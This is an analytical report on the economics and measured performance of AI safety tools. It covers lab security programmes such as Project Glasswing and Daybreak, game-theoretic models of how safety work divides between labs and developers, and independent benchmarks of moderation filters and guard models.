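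A month later, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company decided against a general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry.

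### Selling protection against one's own models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared Anthropic's promotion of Mythos to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million. He called it fear-based marketing but accepted that some of the safety concerns were real, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competitor, and the $100 million was actually the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. But participants would eventually have to pay, so his objection deserves an answer.

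The same now applies to OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was offering a security model only to approved users. In November, OpenAI added two products to Daybreak, its security platform. One automates penetration tests (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) and the other speeds up the preparation of fixes, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, ten times Anthropic's offer.

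The evidence is against the claim that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers repeated an experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Outside Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The research group Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen security benchmarks and found a major advance in developing attacks (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*).

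The more serious objection is that the danger is real and the labs created it. Carlini and colleagues reply that Anthropic did not train the model to attack software, and that the ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* adds that defenders have two advantages: they can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use the newest models while attackers have only widely available open-weight ones.

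This is a good argument for giving defenders access once such models exist, but it doesn't show that the labs had to build them. The point about general progress also doesn't apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws, though it also trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, November 2026). The claim that defenders are safe only while their models are newer than the attackers' may be true, but it also suits a company that sells the newest models, because defenders would have to keep buying them.

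### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful evidence would be how soon other companies independently reach the same level. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If they do, Anthropic could have delayed the danger only briefly by holding back, and the head start it gave defenders was worth having. If they take several years, the bomb-shelter comparison becomes much stronger. Even an accurate forecast would not absolve the labs as a group, because competition among them helps drive the progress.

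A lab's spending is another test of its motives. Searching for flaws uses tokens, which labs sell, while much of the work of fixing flaws falls to people. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said many fixes were still on the way, but admitted that it was adding to the load on an overstretched system. It had originally committed $25 in credits for every $1 in donations. Its search of the OpenBSD operating system cost just under $20,000, and the credits would pay for about 5,000 searches at that price. A lab that mainly wanted to reduce the danger would move money from searching to fixing, and Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support in that direction.

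Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, so it seems to have chosen them for the harm an attack could do, though organisations of that size are also attractive customers. Within about a month of announcing Glasswing, Anthropic launched Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, for its enterprise customers. In October it set up three tiers of access for approved security professionals, with "reduced blocking classifiers", so the filters that prevent misuse now also distinguish one tier from another. The case for a defensive motive will be stronger if small open-source projects can get and afford the same access as banks.

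### Which motives the evidence supports

The public evidence is strongest for the commercial motives. OpenAI's endpoint is free to everyone, but OpenAI ties its usage limits to spending, makes it easiest to use with paid models and has left it on a 2024 version. We would expect this if the endpoint's main purpose were to attract and keep developers. The complement and platform motives are hard to separate here, because developers who buy OpenAI's model also join its platform. AWS may also be motivated by revenue from the filter itself. For security products, the price lists make the revenue motive clear.

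Some evidence suggests that labs also want to prevent harm. OpenAI recommends competitors' child-safety tools and gave up control of gpt-oss-safeguard, though it sacrificed little in either case. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale is better evidence, because the company presumably gave up revenue. But a widely reported attack with the model would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and brought in regulators, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same decision.

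The evidence that labs offer safety tools to influence regulators is circumstantial. It consists of a launch at a peace forum and an invitation to write standards, both of which are also consistent with wanting only to prevent harm. To tell these motives apart, outsiders would need to see a lab do something that prevents harm but brings it no customers or credit. OpenAI could do this by updating its endpoint and raising the limits for developers who buy nothing else from it.

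## How safety work divides between a lab and its customers

A good filter does less for users if developers respond by cutting their own safety work. Labs can also cut back if they expect developers to make up the difference. Two game-theoretic models of how a lab and its customers react to each other give different results when a law sets a minimum standard for developers. A weak law can make products less safe in one model but not in the other. Both models describe safety that companies build into an AI model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests, so their results apply only partly to separate filters.

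### A lab and a developer that share revenue

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe a game between a general-purpose producer, such as a lab, and a specialist that adapts its technology, such as a developer. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The lab then brings the technology to a safety level *g*, and the developer raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more, and each side pays for its own step. Costs rise with the square of the step, so a step twice as large costs four times as much. Each side's utility is its share of the revenue minus its costs:

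lab's utility = *δ* × *r* × *s* − *c*₀ × *g*²

developer's utility = (1 − *δ*) × *r* × *s* − *c*₁ × (*s* − *g*)²

Here *δ* is the lab's share, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for the lab and the developer.

Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last move. The developer moves last and adds safety until the next small improvement costs as much as it earns, which happens when *s* − *g* = (1 − *δ*)*r* / 2*c*₁. This amount does not depend on the lab's level, *g*. The lab can therefore predict that each unit of safety it adds will raise final safety by one unit, and it stops at *g* = *δr* / 2*c*₀.

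Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the two sides split revenue evenly. The lab invests 0.25, the developer adds 0.25, and final safety is 0.50. Each side receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, which leaves it with 0.1875.

The game extends one in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), which studied investment in a model's performance without regulation. In that game too, with costs of this type, how much the developer adds does not depend on how much the lab does. For more general costs, the 2023 paper divides developers into contributors, who improve the technology before selling it, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who don't use it. A developer free-rides if the product is already profitable but even a small improvement would cost more than it earned. A small shop that puts a lab's chatbot on its website and does no safety work of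 its own would be a free-rider.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Suppose a regulator now requires the developer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50, but requires nothing of the lab. The lab can then invest nothing and leave the developer to do all the work. If the developer complies, it receives 0.245 in revenue and pays 0.49², or 0.2401, in costs. The remaining 0.0049 is barely better than leaving the market. The lab receives 0.245 and pays nothing, so its utility rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

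In effect, the rule protects the lab from the consequences of its own neglect. Without it, a lab that invested nothing would end up with a product at 0.25 and a utility of 0.125, because the developer would still add only its usual amount. With the rule, the developer has to make up the whole shortfall or give up the product.

A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but a weaker rule reduces safety more. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 gives the lab a reason to stop investing. At 0.38, safety falls by almost a quarter, while the lab does slightly better than without regulation. Below 0.375, the lab would lose too much revenue by stopping, so it keeps investing as before.

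Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will backfire in this way whenever both sides receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the developer's share is larger. The result does not depend on the even split in this example. In their proof, the two sides learn of the rule and then choose the split that maximises their combined utility. With that split, the lab takes 88 per cent of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before, but final safety is still 0.49 and the developer makes no profit.

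The authors also simulated a version in which both sides can invest in performance as well as safety. When only the developer faced regulation, the lab put all its effort into performance, and the developer brought safety up to the legal minimum. This resembles a common worry that AI labs will build ever more capable models and leave their customers to make them safe.

### Rules that leave both sides better off

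The same formulas give very different results for other rules. The table keeps the even split throughout.

| Rule | Lab's safety level | Final safety | Lab's utility | Developer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Developer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
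| Lab must reach 0.5 and developer must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

With minimums for both, safety doubles and both sides earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone would not achieve this. If the lab invested 0.5 first, the developer would earn more by stopping at 0.75, which would give it 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The lab would then earn 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not invest 0.5. A law that binds both solves this problem. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation, although a company may also hope to shape the rules in its own favour.

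A strict rule for the developer alone also raises safety to 1, but it lets the lab take all the profit. A real developer would probably then drop the product. So one reason to regulate both sides is to keep developers in business. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already spreads duties across model providers, companies that build systems on their models, and organisations that use those systems.

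### One lab and many competing developers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies a model to several competing developers. One of its examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The lab first decides how much to invest in safety. Each developer then bargains with the lab over the fee for using the model, chooses how much safety work to add, and competes with the others for customers. Accidents cost the developers money, through fines or lost reputation, but cost the lab nothing directly. The lab can still charge more for a safer model because it is worth more to developers.

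Safety work in this model means collecting examples and training on them. A developer collects *k* examples that suit its own product. The lab's *n* examples are more general, so they are worth only *n^ρ* of the developer's own, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. (A value of *n* = 1 means that the lab has done no extra safety work.) The developer chooses *k* to minimise the sum of its accident and training costs:

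*Ab* / (*k* + *n^ρ*)^*β* + *λk*

*Ab* measures how much accidents hurt the developer's profits, *β* is how quickly extra examples reduce them, and *λ* is the price of an example. Another example is worth buying as long as it saves more than *λ*. How much it saves depends only on the total the developer already has, including what the lab supplied. The developer therefore aims for a fixed total, *k_m* = (*βAb* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)), and buys whatever is missing:

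*k* = max(0, *k_m* − *n^ρ*)

So each example the lab supplies replaces one of equal value that the developer would have made, until the developer makes none. The total stays at the developer's target until the lab supplies more than that, and then it rises.

Suppose *β* is 1, *ρ* is one half, an example costs the developer $1, and *Ab* is $10,000. The developer's target is the square root of 10,000, or 100 examples. (These figures are invented, as are those for the lab below.)

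| Lab's examples | Their worth in developer's examples | Developer's own examples | Total | Developer's training and accident costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 | $199 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | $50 |

In the first three rows, the lab's work saves the developer money but makes the product no safer. This seriously challenges the claim that free safety tools raise protection across the industry. If real developers behave the same way, which would need to be tested, much of the benefit of a free tool will be lower costs for companies that would have protected their users anyway.

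The challenge is weaker when developers differ, because the lab's work then most helps those that would have done the least without it. In an appendix, Tsoy gives each developer its own target. A careless developer with a target of 20 examples would do no work of its own if the lab supplied the equivalent of 50, but its product would still be much safer than before. A developer with a target of 100 would stay at 100.

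### Why the lab may do too little

The lab's safety work benefits every customer at once, so it can be much cheaper than having each developer do the same job. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that blocking prohibited content is more reliable in the model itself than through overlapping safeguards in every product. In Tsoy's model, the lab also invests more when it has more customers, to the point where developers may do no safety work themselves.

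But the lab receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it has ten customers like the one in the table, pays $0.10 per example, and can capture half of any gain through higher subscription fees. Moving from 625 examples to 2,500 would cost the lab $187.50 and save each developer $25, or $250 in total, so the industry would gain $62.50. The lab would collect only $125 of the $250, which is less than it would spend, so it stops at 625. The developers as a group would be willing to pay for more examples, but each bargains separately, after the lab has invested.

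In this example, the lab's underinvestment wastes money without making anyone less safe, because the developers still bring the total up to 100. If the developers have already stopped doing safety work, the lab's decision determines how safe the products are.

The lab also invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the token, because a per-token charge raises the developer's cost for each sale and leaves less profit to share. Labs usually charge developers by the token, so by this reasoning their pricing weakens their incentive to invest in safety.

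Competition has the opposite effect on developers. Tsoy finds that they invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because some of what each gains from having fewer accidents comes at its rivals' expense. This doesn't mean they invest more than is good for the public, since both industry profit and the paper's main measure of welfare reflect harm to users only when it costs a company money.

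### Why a rule for developers does not backfire here

Suppose a regulator requires every developer in the example to reach a total of 90. They already reach 100, and they would still exceed 90 if the lab stopped work entirely, because each would buy 99 examples instead of 75. The rule gives the lab no insurance, since its customers would make up the shortfall anyway. A minimum of 120 raises safety. The lab stays at 625 examples, worth 25 to each developer, and each developer buys 95. Each developer's training and accident costs rise only from $175 to about $178, and the lab bears part of that increase through lower fees. A much stricter rule could lead developers to stop using the model, or drive the lab out of the market.

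### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Tsoy attributes the different result to the quadratic costs in the model by Laufer and colleagues, and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Competition probably matters least of these. It changes the total that developers aim for, but even a developer without rivals would have a target and make up a shortfall.

The cost functions matter more. Laufer and colleagues assume that each extra unit of safety is worth the same but costs the developer more than the last, so the developer adds a fixed amount. Tsoy assumes that each example costs the same but is worth less as the total grows, so the developer aims for a fixed total. Tsoy gets similar results with other curves for the cost of accidents, but keeps the price of an example constant. In practice, the value of extra safety probably falls and its cost probably rises. If so, developers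 would make up only part of a shortfall. A large bank with its own data and safety staff may come close to Tsoy's developer, but a two-person company is unlikely to.

When the lab and its customers agree terms may matter just as much. Laufer and colleagues assume that the two sides fix their revenue shares before the lab invests, so a lab that does less keeps the same share. Tsoy assumes that they agree the fee afterwards, so a lab that leaves more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee. The lab then doesn't gain by doing less, even if its customers can't make up the whole shortfall.

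In practice, developers usually see a price list after the lab has built the model, which is closer to Tsoy's version. But the price can reflect the lab's safety work only if developers can judge how safe the model is. If they can't, a careless lab can charge as much as a careful one, and the warning from Laufer and colleagues applies again. A regulator that wants to set a standard for developers alone should first make sure they can get reliable information about the models they buy.

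### Who pays for accidents

Laufer and colleagues model the extra revenue that a safer product earns, but not accidents. In Tsoy's main model, the developers pay for every accident. In a version in the appendix, a law moves some of this liability to the lab without increasing the total. Safety does not change, because the lab raises its fees to cover the cost.

This conflicts with a standard result in the economics of accident law, associated with Steven Shavell. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little. The results conflict because Tsoy assumes that, when the lab is liable, it bargains with each developer over the developer's safety work as well as the fee. A large customer might negotiate such a contract, but a small developer accepts the lab's standard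 terms. Shavell's result is therefore likely to be the better guide for small developers, whatever the liability rules are.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The formula for *k_m* relies on accidents becoming steadily rarer with more training and each one costing the developer money. A disaster could cause far more harm than the developer could pay for, so the developer would have too little reason to prevent it and would set its target too low. The model by Laufer and colleagues uses a single number for every kind of safety, so it can't distinguish a rude reply from help with a biological weapon. Neither model is a good basis for deciding who should prevent the worst harms.

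### How far the models fit a separate filter

A separate filter removes a share of the model's harmful replies, whereas in both games the developer's work simply adds to the model's safety. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful replies in every million and a filter catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 reach users. If the lab halves the number of harmful replies, the same filter lets through only 10. But each percentage point increase in the share caught now stops half a harmful reply per million instead of one, so the developer has less reason to pay for a good filter or put up with its false alarms. Displacement is therefore still likely, but it may not be one for one.

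*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) lists three ways that computer security research combines the efforts of several parties: total effort, where everyone's work adds up; weakest link, where the least protected point determines the outcome; and best shot, where only the strongest defence counts. Laufer and colleagues use a form of total effort, as does Tsoy. A model and a filter that check the same reply are closer to best shot, since either can stop it. An agent that reads web pages is closer to weakest link, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered route. If a developer forgets to scan tool responses, more work by the lab on filtering the final output may not help much.

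Another difference is that in both games, a safer product is never a worse one. In practice, a developer might loosen a strict filter or switch it off because of its false alarms, even if the filter is free.

In Tsoy's model, the lab invests in safety because it can then charge higher fees. The supplier of a free filter has no such incentive unless the filter helps sell something else. The theory therefore predicts that suppliers will neglect free filters once the filters are good enough to attract customers. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which still runs on a model from 2024, fits that prediction.

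Improving a security product can reduce the number of people who use it. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) shows this for computer networks, where each protected machine also makes its neighbours safer. As the product improves, some owners stop paying for it and rely on everyone else's protection. This should be a smaller problem for AI filters, because a filter on one company's chatbot does little for the users of another.

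A developer that rents a complete filter may add nothing to it, leaving it mainly to check whether the filter works. A third model, from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), fits this situation better. In it, a vendor decides how much to reduce harm and a customer decides how closely to monitor the result. The customer monitors less as the vendor's product gets safer, which is another form of displacement. It also monitors less when switching vendors is expensive, because evidence of a fault is of little use to a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave. With less monitoring, regulators are less likely to find proof of harm, so the vendor has less to fear from doing a poor job.

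In one worked example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it only to 37 per cent when switching costs are high, and to 27 per cent when they are lower. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero, and the customer then stops monitoring altogether. A customer can therefore safely do less if somebody else has both the access to check the tool and the power to penalise its supplier.

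## How well the tools perform when outsiders test them

A safety filter is close to what economists call a credence good, a product, such as a car repair, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. People may complain when the filter blocks their harmless messages, but the developer usually hears nothing when it misses a harmful one, and can use the filter for years without learning how much gets through.

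A developer can look for misses by reading messages the filter let through, but this is slow. If 1 per cent of messages are harmful and the filter catches three quarters of them, only about one in 400 of the messages that get through is harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would find one miss every three hours or so, and would need about two months of full-time work to find 100.

Customers notice false alarms more than misses, so a supplier has more reason to reduce false alarms. If this incentive shapes the products, commercial filters should flag few harmless messages and miss many harmful ones.

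A test on messages with known labels gives buyers the information they lack, but it matters who runs it. Suppliers choose the tests when they publish scores for their own tools. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, mention a company whose published ranking of 24 filters puts its own products at the top of most categories. Jigsaw reported AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for its Perspective API. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, also measured 0.97 on a dataset that Jigsaw had released, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on three other datasets.

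### Five commercial services and hate speech

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The hateful texts in Civil Comments and HateXplain are mostly explicit, while those in SBIC and ToxiGen are mostly implicit, relying on stereotypes or hints instead of slurs. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

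Each cell in the table gives the percentage of hateful texts that the service missed, then the percentage of harmless texts that it flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 | 25 / 13 | 52 / 7 |
| Google text moderation | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 | 22 / 50 | 36 / 39 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 | 42 / 32 | 64 / 16 |
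| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 | 53 / 9 | 33 / 6 |
| Perspective API | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 | 55 / 22 | 75 / 1 |

OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen are probably a mistake. The paper reports an accuracy of 70.3 per cent for the endpoint on that dataset, but error rates of 33 and 6 per cent would mean about 81 per cent. A miss rate of 56 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent would fit both the accuracy and the F1 score in the paper. If those rates are correct, every service missed more than a third of the hate in ToxiGen, and OpenAI's missed over half.

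The services missed more hate when it was implicit, and their false alarms were worst on HateXplain, where the texts are short and full of offensive words. This suggests that they rely heavily on individual words. To check, the team replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's scores changed least, perhaps partly because in 2022 it had added artificial training sentences to correct this kind of error. Google's service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless.

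The team also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong verdict, then read about 2,000 of the errors. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. Two kinds of false alarm silence people whom the filter should protect. Counter-speech, which challenges hate and often repeats its language, made up 6 to 9 per cent of each service's false alarms. Slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use made up 10 per cent of OpenAI's, but the team found none among Google's or Perspective's.

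The same research group had found much of this earlier, when it tested four of the five services for *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024). The researchers concluded that bias in texts about women had mostly gone, while bias in texts about LGBTQ+ people and people of colour remained. They also suspected that Amazon had trained its service on the Jigsaw data behind Civil Comments, because the service did so much better on Civil Comments than on other datasets.

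These results only partly support the prediction that commercial filters miss a lot and flag little. Perspective's results on ToxiGen and OpenAI's on both implicit datasets fit it well. Google's service instead misses little and flags between 39 and 77 per cent of harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen caution because it assumed people would review the flags, but an application that automatically blocks flagged texts would be almost unusable at that rate.

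### Guard models, commercial filters and general models compared

BELLS-O covers far more kinds of harm. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a supplier of filters, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. To test ordinary moderation, they used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. They asked general-purpose models, in one sentence, whether each prompt was harmful. The table shows some of the results for prompts.

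| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial filter | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
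| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard model | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.08 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Commercial filter | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | Not timed | Not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Commercial filter | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed | Not timed |
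| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best-known tools did poorly. OpenAI's endpoint missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts and Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed three in ten, while a free download from Alibaba missed one in twenty. The endpoint's detection rate had changed by only 0.1 points since a run about six months earlier, as one would expect from a model that dates from 2024. Apart from Lakera Guard, the weaker tools raised few false alarms but missed many harmful prompts, which fits the prediction from the credence-good argument.

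Some harmful prompts get through because they fall outside the categories a filter covers. Microsoft's filter has four: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It caught 90 per cent of the hateful prompts but only 7 per cent of those about cyberattacks. On the four test categories closest to its own, it caught an average of 87 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for OpenAI's endpoint and 94 per cent for Qwen3Guard, although Microsoft's figures come from a single run. A developer who assumes that a "content safety" service checks for fraud or hacking would have a serious gap in protection.

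The false-alarm figures are probably too low for all the systems, because Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline prompts, which cause many of the false alarms in practice. The test also used only 300 harmless prompts, so a system that raised no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent. If Qwen3Guard had that rate and 1 per cent of real messages were harmful, only about 42 per cent of the messages it flagged would be harmful. For OpenAI's endpoint, at the rates in the table, the figure would be about 25 per cent.

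A tool can score better in an outside test than in its supplier's own. In BELLS-O, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 82 per cent of harmful model replies and flagged 3 per cent of harmless ones. In Meta's own test on English replies, it caught 69 per cent of harmful ones and flagged 11 per cent of harmless ones, presumably because Meta used harder examples.

Independent testers can also favour a product by accident. In an early run of BELLS-O, the small Ministral model scored 97 per cent, well ahead of the other systems. The team had generated some of the harmful prompts with another Mistral model, and suspected that Ministral recognised the related model's style. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94 per cent and no other system's score changed much.

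### Policies that the developer writes

Newer guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are meant to apply whatever policy the developer gives them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately they do so. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to generate 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and three policies for each. The easiest policy has about 16 separate rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The hardest has about 33 and rewrites everything in terms of invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. A model succeeds only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

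| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

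The scoring is harsh, as it was in OpenAI's own test with several policies. If errors were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 94 per cent of the time would get all 16 right in only 37 per cent of cases. One wrong rule in the list might not matter to the many developers who only need to know whether to block a message, but it would matter to a user who appeals and wants to know which rule they broke.

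The harsh scoring doesn't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's performance falls so sharply when rules have exceptions. By the same arithmetic, it would be right on about 87 per cent of individual rules at that level, against about 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. It does much better when it judges one rule at a time, so it seems to have trouble combining the rules, not interpreting them. Judging them separately takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out in advance which exceptions belong with which rule. A developer with a complicated policy would do better to simplify it before buying a larger model.

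Zhang and colleagues also found that models often matched keywords without accounting for who made a claim or whether the speaker rejected it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as endorsed by the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. Older classifiers had similar trouble with counter-speech, so the newer method has at best reduced that weakness.

The benchmark has its own errors. Its answer key comes from a majority vote of language models, and human experts agreed with it on just over 90 per cent of the sample they reviewed, so some answers marked wrong may be right. ByteDance's own model came fifth of the ten general models on the main measure, which is some evidence that the company did not design the test to favour it.

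### Finance, medicine and law

Some harmful requests are hard to recognise without expert knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. A request for ways to hide large haircuts may therefore be a request for help with fraud, although it contains no alarming word. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,275 such prompts and replies, and a guard model trained to recognise them. The team came from the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank.

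OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective had F1 scores below 1 out of 100 on this test, and Microsoft's filter scored 14 on prompts and 3 on replies. Llama Guard 3, an older model than the one in BELLS-O, scored 71 on prompts and 84 on replies. The team's own model, ExpGuard, scored 93 on both.

The scores near zero are mostly due to the commercial services not covering some of the harms tested. The test counts unqualified professional advice and misinformation as harmful, but OpenAI has no category for either. Some labels are also debatable. One example labeled harmful asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints, which many trial lawyers would see as part of their job. Language models assigned the labels, and experts checked only the financial ones.

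ExpGuard also had an advantage, because its training data came from the same process as the test. When Choi and colleagues removed the financial, medical and legal examples from its training, its score on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, barely above the 84.4 of WildGuard, an earlier open guard model. Its score on replies hardly changed. Specialised training data therefore seems to help a filter spot disguised requests much more than it helps it recognise harmful answers. A bank that uses a general moderation service would be wise to assume that the service doesn't check for financial misconduct.

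### Languages other than English

There is little independent evidence on how the tools perform in languages other than English. The tests of hate speech and professional topics used only English, and the main moderation test in BELLS-O was almost entirely in English. Suppliers have published more evidence. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught far fewer unsafe replies in other languages than in English.

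In a separate part of BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues had a language model translate several hundred prompts into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-5.2 caught 89 per cent of the harmful ones, about the same as in the English test. Mistral Large 3's detection rate fell from 90 to 66 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 65 to 41 per cent. The comparison is rough because the English test also included other prompts, and some translations may have been poor. False alarms stayed at 1 per cent or less for nearly all the general models.

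A model's results in English therefore poorly predict its results in Zulu. Waibl and colleagues did not test OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard on the translations, so developers who serve speakers of these languages have almost no outside evidence about the tools they are most likely to use.

### Default thresholds and old datasets

Suppliers can reply, and are partly right, that these tests are unfair because auditors use default thresholds that a competent customer would adjust. Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more. OpenAI's endpoint had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.87 on all four datasets. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard caught 95 per cent of harmful prompts in strict mode but would have caught only 82 per cent in loose mode.

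A better threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks texts badly. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Choosing a threshold also requires a few hundred labelled examples of harmful messages, which small developers rarely have, so they usually have to accept the performance at the default setting. Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective, which Jigsaw is closing, offered much guidance on thresholds.

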